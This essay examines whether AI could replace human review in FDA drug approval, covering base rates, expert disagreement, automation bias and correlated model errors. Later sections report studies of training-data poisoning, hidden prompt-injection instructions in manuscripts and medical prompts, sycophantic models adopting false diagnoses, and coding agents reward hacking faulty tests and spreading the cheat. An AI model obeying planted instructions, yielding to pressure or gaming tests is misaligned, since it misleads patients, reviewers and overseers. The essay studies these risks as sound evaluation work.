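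In other cases researchers measured the wrong thing. The extra heartbeats in CAST were a surrogate endpoint for survival, and the surrogate improved while survival got worse. The same thing happened with torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%. In a trial of about 15,000 people that ended early in 2006, 93 died on torcetrapib and 59 on the comparison treatment. Most cardiologists would have predicted fewer heart attacks from the cholesterol results, and more papers on torcetrapib and cholesterol would have strengthened that wrong prediction.

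Studies that don't assign treatment at random are prone to confounding. People who choose a treatment often differ from those who don't, and those differences may be what affects their health. For years, studies that followed women after menopause found that those who took hormones had less heart disease, often by 40% to 50%. Then the Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or placebo, and reported in 2002 that the hormone group had about 29% more heart disease. In the earlier studies, women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier already. Researchers still disagree about how much this explains the difference between the results and how much is due to age, since women in the trial started hormones later in life.

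A sharp reader could have suspected that the hormones did not cause all of the apparent benefit. In one study from the 1980s, women who took oestrogen were also less likely to die from accidents, murder or suicide, which hormones are unlikely to prevent. An AI that has read all the published studies should be very good at noticing such clues. Statisticians can also adjust for recorded differences, such as smoking or income. But if nobody recorded how carefully the women looked after themselves, an AI cannot work out from the published data how much of the benefit came from the hormones.

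### When nine in ten drugs fail

Because most new drugs fail, an AI's endorsement is less reliable than its accuracy suggests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that an AI correctly identifies 90% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't. It endorses 90 of the 100 drugs that work, but also 90 of the 900 that don't. Half of its endorsements are therefore wrong, even though it is right about 900 of the 1,000 drugs.

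The 10% figure is roughly realistic. Human trials have three phases, which test safety, then early signs of benefit, then benefit in a large group. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reproduces FDA figures showing that about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2, and 25% to 30% from phase 3, so about 6% get through all three. An industry analysis covering 2011 to 2020 found that more than half of drugs passed phase 3, but that the overall rate was similar, at about 8%. Companies also drop some effective drugs because they wouldn't sell.

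In every row of the table, the AI has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and only the share of drugs that work changes. The last row uses an invented share for a kind of product that nearly always works.

| Share of drugs that work | Endorsements that are right | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (entering phase 1) | 36% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 28% (entering phase 3) | 78% | 96% |
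| 95% | 99% | 32% |

The AI's judgment that a new drug doesn't work is much more trustworthy than its judgment that one does. A company could sensibly use such an AI to decide which candidates to drop, though it would also drop one in ten of the drugs that work.

If 10% of similar drugs work, the AI would need a specificity of about 99.5% to justify the 95% in its report on the heart drug. Out of 1,000 such drugs, it could wrongly endorse only about 5 of the 900 that don't work. A well-run trial comes closer to this than the AI does. Suppose a trial detects 90% of the drugs that work and wrongly favours 2.5% of those that don't. It would pass 90 good drugs and about 22 bad ones, so 80% of its positive results would be right. If those drugs went through a second trial, 99% of the ones that passed both would work. This arithmetic is one reason the FDA has traditionally expected two such trials.

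By the same calculation, the AI might supplement trials without replacing them. If it endorsed a drug and a single trial then found that the drug worked, there would be about a 97% chance that it does work, provided that the AI and the trial don't tend to make the same mistakes. An accurate forecast could provide much of the evidence that a second trial would. But someone would first have to show that the AI has a specificity of 90% for drugs of that kind.

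### Testing forecasts of trial results

A fair test has to use trials that had not reported results when the AI made its forecast. Otherwise the model may be repeating an answer from its training text rather than predicting one. Insilico Medicine, a drug discovery company, met this condition by publishing dated forecasts for a small number of phase 2 trials. In 2023 it reported that 79% of its forecasts for trials with results had been correct. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two-thirds of drugs fail to move on from phase 2, and a forecaster who predicted failure every time would be right about 67% of the time.

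Another kind of test suggests that the literature contains clues experts miss. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Guessing would give 50%. The studies mostly reported laboratory findings, though, and choosing between two written results is easier than saying whether a drug will reduce deaths.

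Both tests used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and current systems may well do better. Proving it will be slow, because Phase 3 trials take one to four years and developers replace their models every few months. By the time a forecast about deaths can be scored, the model that made it is out of date. Evaluators can get an answer sooner by cutting off a model's training text at some past date and asking about trials whose results were published afterwards, but they have to be sure that the text contains none of those results.

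### How much new evidence a drug needs

In *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, an August 2026 essay from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the law professor Wendy Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi argue that regulators shouldn't ask for the same evidence every time if the need for a trial depends on what is still unknown. They want the FDA to say which uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve. They think the agency should accept laboratory data, a validated model or a small targeted study when one of these can resolve it, and insist on a randomised trial when nothing else can.

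Their example of a trial that may add little is one that tests a biosimilar, a near copy of a biological medicine such as an antibody. Living cells produce these medicines, so a copy is never exactly identical. Trials have already shown that the original works, so the only open question is whether the copy is close enough to do the same. Laboratory instruments can compare the two molecules in great detail, and a small study in people can check that the body absorbs and clears them alike. A trial that counted recoveries would be less sensitive, because the variation among patients would hide a small difference between the products. In October 2025 the FDA proposed to stop asking for such trials in many cases. Niazi, who has long argued for this, has an interest in the outcome because he develops biological drugs, but the reasoning is sound without relying on his authority.

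This is the situation in the last row of the table, where nearly every candidate works and an endorsement is nearly always right. An AI that judged biosimilars from laboratory data could be very reliable because the original drug had already been tested on patients in trials.

At the other extreme, Epstein and Niazi describe a first-in-class Alzheimer's drug, aimed at a mechanism that nobody has shown to affect the disease in humans. They say no algorithm's confidence can replace a trial of such a drug. They would also require developers to test any model used in an approval against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models, and to show reviewers the model's training data and known failures. In its draft framework for AI, the FDA likewise assesses whether a model is credible for one specific decision.

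Prediction might improve enough that a trial is no longer the only way to resolve the uncertainty about a new mechanism. If AI forecasts built up a long record of being right about new mechanisms, less uncertainty would remain before a trial, and by Epstein and Niazi's principle the demand for evidence should shrink too. But that record doesn't exist yet, and only trials can supply it. If regulators stopped requiring trials of new mechanisms, they would also stop finding out whether the forecasts were accurate.

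Most drugs fall between a biosimilar and a drug with a new mechanism. If the heart drug is the sixth member of a class whose first five members all reduced deaths in large trials, the AI's 95% could be reasonable, and the FDA might accept a smaller trial to check the dose and look for unexpected harm. If the case for the drug rests on its effect on heart rhythm and a plausible explanation of why that should help, the drug is in the same position as encainide and flecainide before CAST.

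## How good is the human check that an AI would replace?

An AI that judges a heart drug should be compared with the human reviewers it would replace, and they make mistakes. In the otto-SR tests, human researchers missed nearly a fifth of the relevant studies, and in the published MAI-DxO study, physicians who could consult reference materials solved 36% of the hard cases. Error rates like these can't be calculated for many expert judgements, because nobody ever learns the correct answer. Researchers can still measure how often experts disagree, and when two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong.

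### How often experts disagree

Pathologists often disagree when they read liver biopsies. Non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH) is a serious form of fatty liver disease in which the liver is also inflamed and contains swollen, damaged cells. Drug companies have used biopsies to decide which patients may enter a trial and whether a drug has worked. *Discordant pathological diagnosis of non‐alcoholic fatty liver disease* compares two readings of biopsies from 150 patients, one by pathologists at the patients' own hospitals and one by two liver specialists. The hospital pathologists diagnosed NASH in 54% of the patients and the specialists in 34%. The two readings gave the same diagnosis for only 50.7% of the patients. If the diagnosis was a simple yes or no, assigning it at random at those two rates would have produced agreement on about 49%.

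Some of this is a difference in strictness, since the specialists scored every feature lower. A hospital could correct for that, as it could for an AI's overconfidence. Disagreement about ballooning is a worse problem. *Inter-observer and Intra-observer Agreement in Pathological Evaluation of Non-alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease* reports how closely pathologists agreed when scoring 96 biopsies, on a scale where 1 means identical scores and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.65 for fat and 0.50 for scarring, but 0.01 for ballooning.

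Pathologists also contradict themselves. In a study published by Sara Jackson and colleagues in 2017, US pathologists reread the same breast biopsies at least nine months later. They repeated a diagnosis of invasive cancer 92% of the time, but a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

The FDA has a similar problem with reports of side effects. Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients send in reports of harm, and safety reviewers decide whether the drug probably caused it. They consider when the patient took the drug, what else she was taking, and whether the problem went away when she stopped. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), which several FDA staff co-wrote, calls this process "not well defined beyond general principles". It describes a study in which three experts rated how likely the drug was to have caused the harm. When the researchers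 reduced the ratings to two groups, roughly "at least possible" and "unlikely or impossible to assess", all three agreed on 61% of the reports.

That figure allows a rough estimate of how often each expert was right. Suppose that every report has a correct answer, that each expert finds it with the same probability q, and that their errors are independent. All three then agree with probability

q³ + (1 − q)³

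which is 0.61 when q is about 0.85. An AI that was right about every report would therefore score only 85% if researchers marked it against one of these experts, and about 94% against the majority of the three. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, each of them is right less often than 85%. Ball and colleagues add that in many situations there is no human baseline at all from which to set a minimum standard for an AI.

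### Doctors working with an AI

In most experiments, a person and an AI working together have not outperformed the better of the two alone, though a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge of an AI usually expects them to. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The results are in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores to make different tests comparable. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

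When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but adding a person to a better AI made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. They cite experiments in which Cabrera and colleagues used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

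| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

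The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, while the physicians wrote their own prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Goh and colleagues also warn that the 92% does not justify diagnosis without doctors, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case.

Later results are more encouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4 that gave its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and commented on where they differed. Doctors scored 75% with conventional references, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first. The paper reports the AI's score alone as 87% in one place and 90% in another, but neither differs from the assisted doctors' scores by a statistically significant amount.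 A good interface let the doctors roughly catch up with the AI, but there was no sign that they improved on it.

AI also helped physicians make treatment decisions in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Specialists may gain less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an AI's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists.

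Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their 2024 analysis in October 2026 with 420 newer papers. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain, and many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date. Newer models are unlikely to strengthen the case for a human check, though, because the 2024 analysis found that the combination beat both people alone and AI alone only when people were the stronger partner, and that will happen less often as AI improves.

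### When the AI is wrong

A human reviewer is most useful when the AI is wrong. The strongest evidence against relying on reviewers in those cases is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside what they believed were suggestions from a new AI. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the AI's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

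Training in the weaknesses of AI does not solve the problem. In the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three altered cases account for the whole gap, the flawed advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points on average.

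This trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help that the second group never received rather than harm from bad advice. In both experiments, the AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. That could make the results too pessimistic, since doctors who notice frequent errors become suspicious. But rare errors may be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has just seen 19 correct verdicts in a row has little reason to expect the twentieth to be wrong.

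Doctors have done better with automated readings of electrocardiograms. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They caught the other three-quarters, perhaps because the tracing was in front of them. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and that various measures reduce it but none reliably removes it.

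### When a review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer who catches some of an AI's errors will also overturn some correct verdicts. Suppose an AI judges 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20, but she also overturns 3% of the 950 correct verdicts, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The total is 48.5, or 4.85%, so her review has removed a net one or two errors. If she overturns 4% of the correct verdicts instead, the total rises to 58, or 5.8%, which is higher than the AI's error rate without review.

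In general, if the AI's error rate is e, the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, and she wrongly overturns a share w of its correct verdicts, then

total error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

and the review reduces errors only if w is less than c × e ÷ (1 − e). On a yes-or-no question, this means that more than half of her corrections have to be right. At 3%, she makes 58.5 corrections and 30 of them are right, which is barely enough.

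The table applies the same reviewer, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 3% of correct verdicts, to three different AIs.

| AI's error rate | Error rate after review | Wrongful overturning at which review stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 15% |
| 5% | 4.85% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The reviewer halves the errors of the weakest AI but more than triples those of the best one. If a hospital introduces a review when its AI is mediocre and keeps it unchanged as the AI improves, the review could start harming patients.

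These totals count all errors equally. If the 30 errors the reviewer catches are harmful drugs that the AI endorsed, and the 28.5 she adds are good drugs that reach patients a year late, an agency might reasonably want the review anyway. But it would need to know how often she catches the AI's errors and how often she adds her own, and few institutions measure either.

### Losing the skill to check

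Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors if the AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that this raises the share of examinations in which doctors find an adenoma by about 8 percentage points. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others.

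*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after AI was introduced. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the same doctors did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop, which appeared at several centres and among most of the doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior".

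The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the drop in the detection rate may have another cause. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the patients probably differed in other ways and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

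Workload is another possible explanation. The 19 doctors did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so the missed growths were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

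Later evidence is mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the studies inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors' unassisted skills neither improved nor declined. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which the AI helped doctors of every skill level. But that study measured detection with the AI available, and deskilling would show up when doctors work without it.

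If the AI is always available and nearly always right, a hospital can perhaps accept some loss of skill among its staff, as people have accepted with mental arithmetic. That loss is harder to accept in someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. An FDA reviewer who spends five years approving an AI's summaries of heart trials may become much worse at noticing a bad one, though nobody has yet tested this.

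### Making the review work

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, calls this a flawed safeguard because it assumes that doctors who are already short of time can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of systems whose workings they cannot see. In his example, an endocrinologist judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Agreeing with the AI is therefore easier and safer for her, even if she thinks it is wrong.

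One reply is that these faults come from how hospitals organise the review. The endocrinologist might do better if she recorded her own judgement before seeing the AI's, could inspect the evidence behind its verdict, and had enough time.

When experts judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, the two opinions stay independent, which makes them more useful in combination. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* describes experiments in which people and machines classified the same items separately and the researchers combined their answers statistically. A person paired with a machine could outperform a pair of machines, even when each machine was more accurate than the person.

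The trial by Everett and colleagues gives less support to judging first. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did just as well overall as those who answered first, and scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI was usually right, so following it did little harm. The order should matter most when the AI is wrong, and the researchers didn't plant any errors. In the group that answered first, doctors pasted their answers in along with the case. The AI had instructions to form its own view before considering them, but the researchers found signs that its "independent" analysis leaned towards the doctors' answers. Withholding those answers from the AI would prevent this.

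Seeing the evidence is different from reading the AI's account of its reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the step-by-step reasoning a chatbot displays encourages people to defer even when it doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer, and they would discourage developers from showing it to users at all. That seems too strong if the displayed reasoning includes something a reviewer can check. FDA safety reviewers were reluctant to let an AI judge whether drugs had caused harm, but they welcomed one that finds duplicate case reports. It groups likely duplicates and displays the details they share, so a reviewer can quickly confirm a match. Some reviewers said it found duplicates they would have missed.

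Explanations may also work better when reviewers find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In studies that told people how their cases had turned out, explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone. In studies without that feedback, explanations were associated with worse results. Other differences between the studies could be responsible. For the heart drug, feedback would take years, but an agency could train its reviewers on old drugs whose effects are now known, with some wrong AI verdicts mixed in. The agency could also use the training to measure how many errors each reviewer catches and how many correct verdicts they overturn.

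The evidence about time is less direct. The physicians who made better treatment decisions with GPT-4 also spent longer on each case, but the trial did not test whether the extra time was the reason.

Review by specialists has worked in at least one demanding setting. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial published in 2026, general cardiologists assessed difficult cases with the help of AMIE, a medical AI from Google. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually spotted these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. The true hallucination rate may be higher, because the cardiologists could report only what they noticed.

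Dividing the work may help too. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation. For the heart drug, the AI could find the trials and extract the data, and a cardiologist could decide whether the trials measured the right outcome.

An agency could also send the verdicts a reviewer disputes to a panel instead of letting her overturn them by herself. Suppose the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly disputes 3% of correct verdicts works with a panel that decides 90% of disputed cases correctly. Of the 58.5 disputed cases in 1,000, about 6 end up wrong. With the 20 errors she missed, the total error rate is 2.6%, roughly half that of the AI alone. The panel reads only about 59 cases, but the reviewer still has to judge all 1,000, so the agency gets better decisions without saving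 much of her time.

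## Do machines go wrong in different ways from human experts?

Suppose that an AI and a panel of cardiologists would each misjudge 5% of new heart drugs. They could still differ a great deal in whether a second opinion would catch their mistakes, and in whether a company with a bad drug could cause those mistakes on purpose. The FDA would need to consider both differences, as well as price, when choosing between them.

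### Mistakes that checkers share

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and do so independently, the second catches nine in ten of the errors that get past the first. Together they miss only 1%. Two copies of one AI with identical blind spots still miss 10%, because the second copy overlooks exactly what the first did. Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If each checker misses a share p of the errors, the share that both miss is

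p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between the checkers' errors | Errors that both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% |

The two middle correlations are real measurements from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which language models judged which of two responses was better, using pairs with a trusted answer. The errors of ten judges built from five small models had an average correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

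The same correlations show how little a large panel adds. A panel of n judges with correlation ρ carries about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges. The ten judges built from small models were therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading models to about 1.4. At a correlation of 0.56, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two. This equivalent number describes how precisely the panel's average vote estimates the answer, and doesn't directly predict how often the majority is right.

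An earlier and much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Adding a second model from a competitor therefore gives less protection against errors than it might seem to, and may give even less as models improve.

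Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key, which would also make models look wrong together, as *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out. But a vote among models can fail even when one of them has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

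Human experts share mistakes too. Before the CAST trial, a patient who asked a second cardiologist about suppressing extra heartbeats might well have received the same bad advice, because both doctors had learned the same theory. Still, a profession usually includes people who trained elsewhere or doubt the prevailing theory, while a single popular model may produce millions of verdicts with no dissent among them.

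Kim and colleagues simulated how this could affect job applicants. Twenty firms with the same vacancy each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. But a patient whose symptoms confuse the leading models could similarly get the same wrong answer at every hospital she tries.

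### Misleading a machine on purpose

A model can learn falsehoods that someone has planted in its training text. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues tested this by adding false medical text to a copy of a popular training collection. According to NYU Langone, whose researchers ran the study, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the text significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, puts the increase at 4.8% on questions meant to provoke such answers. The model's scores on standard tests did not change, according to the same review, so a hospital that checked only those scores would not have detected the problem.

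The researchers also built a screen that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The attack was a simulation, so it shows that such an attack can work, but not that anyone has carried one out on a commercial model.

In July 2025, Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* identified 18 papers on a public research archive that contained instructions invisible to human readers. Most of the instructions told an AI to review the paper favourably. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the document it is judging as the same kind of text. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers, but Lin replies that a genuine trap would not need to benefit the author.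 Lin also thinks 18 is an undercount, since authors could remove the instructions before posting a public copy.

How well planted instructions work depends heavily on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in 898 conference papers and compared 12 models' scores with and without it. Of the papers that had scored below the acceptance threshold, about 71% rose above it with the instruction when Gemini-3-Flash was the reviewer, but under 2% did with GPT-5.4. Planted instructions can also affect medical advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models in simulated conversations, and the planted instructions produced unsafe recommendations in 94.4% of trials.

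People can't sway an FDA official with text she can't see, but they can bribe, flatter or threaten her. Human reviewers also break rules without outside pressure. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, report that they rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had used AI after explicitly agreeing not to. The organisers caught these reviewers by hiding instructions in the papers under review, which left traces in any review an AI wrote. They admit this probably caught only the most careless offenders.

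Fraud by authors can mislead both human and AI reviewers. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* mentions one publisher that retracted 8,000 fraudulent articles in 2023. Human editors and referees had approved those articles, and an AI that reads the whole medical literature would have read them too.

The larger difference is that a trick that fools an AI can be reused. Bribing an official gets a company one approval and leaves a witness who might talk, but a company that finds wording that fools the FDA's AI can use it in every application, as can its competitors, until somebody notices. A defence, once built, also works on every application. Lin suggests that journals compare the text a computer extracts from a file with the text visible on the page, and an agency could do this automatically for every document it receives.

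### Saying what the system has reason to doubt

A language model can contain accurate information and still give an answer that contradicts it, much as a witness can know the truth and say something else. In a model, this can happen without a bribe or a plan to deceive.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models can go along with a false claim even when they have the information to reject it. The models tested could match two names for the same drug, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol, almost perfectly. But when asked to explain why one was safer than the other, GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied for all 50 drugs. When the researchers told them that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, both models refused and gave the right reason for 47 of the 50.

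Those models are old, but newer ones still sometimes agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a description of a patient's symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a different, incorrect diagnosis, without adding any medical information. On average, the models adopted the incorrect diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When it was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%.

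Doubt alone changed many answers. A patient who disagreed mildly and suggested no other diagnosis changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for a particular disease. So if a cardiologist asks the AI whether it is sure about the heart drug and it changes its answer, she has learned very little about the drug.

The user's apparent status matters too. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) used false claims to challenge five models' correct medical answers. The models gave in 9.0% of the time to users who said they were physicians and 5.1% of the time to laypeople. One model almost never gave in to anybody, which suggests that developers can largely prevent the problem. The most advanced models seem to be less sycophantic, but *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026)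 found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still occasionally yielded to pressure about patients' records.

Human experts also tell people what they want to hear. Some doctors prescribe antibiotics for colds because patients insist, and an FDA reviewer may hesitate to contradict a director who wants a drug approved. Experts with a financial interest may shade their conclusions even when nobody pressures them. Agencies can ask people to declare their shareholdings and consulting fees, but disclosure can't reveal a model's tendency to agree. The only way to find it is to push back on the model's correct answers and see whether it changes them.

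A good score or good calibration on neutral questions is therefore only part of the evidence the FDA needs. In practice, the manufacturer will write most of the documents and argue for its drug with great authority. An agency should test the AI under those conditions, and should record its verdict before telling it what anyone else thinks.

### Using one AI to check another

A second AI assigned to review the first one's work may miss most of its errors. Hossain and colleagues found that two leading models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If each model is wrong about 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 62% of the time (7.7 × 8%). The second model would therefore catch fewer than four in ten of the first one's errors, despite being right in 92% of all cases.

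If a doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, a doctor who is right only 80% of the time would catch eight in ten of the AI's mistakes, though she would also dispute many of its correct verdicts. This may be why, in the experiments that combined independent judgements, a less accurate person could be a better partner for a machine than a second machine.

Using an AI to measure another AI's accuracy has a related flaw. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This method counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, particularly those from the same company.

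Changing the method of checking may help more than changing the model. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that checks an argument step by step with two that judge it as a whole. There were 15 problems that at least one of the three systems got wrong, but only two that all three got wrong. Changing the model also helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. For the heart drug, a second AI that recalculates the death rates from the original data would probably be more useful than one that reads the first AI's report and gives an opinion.

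AI agents can also influence one another, as committee members do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One of the automatic tests in each problem was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. An agent that cheated was therefore presenting work as finished when it had good reason to know it wasn't.

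Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This may be partly because the teammate's code showed them how to cheat. But acceptance also mattered, because agents copied an identical cheat less often when it was recorded as rejected.

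In one experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat themselves, although nearly all of them could see that the reviewer had rejected it. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the automatic tests had accepted a cheat. In one comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat with no label, and 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one.

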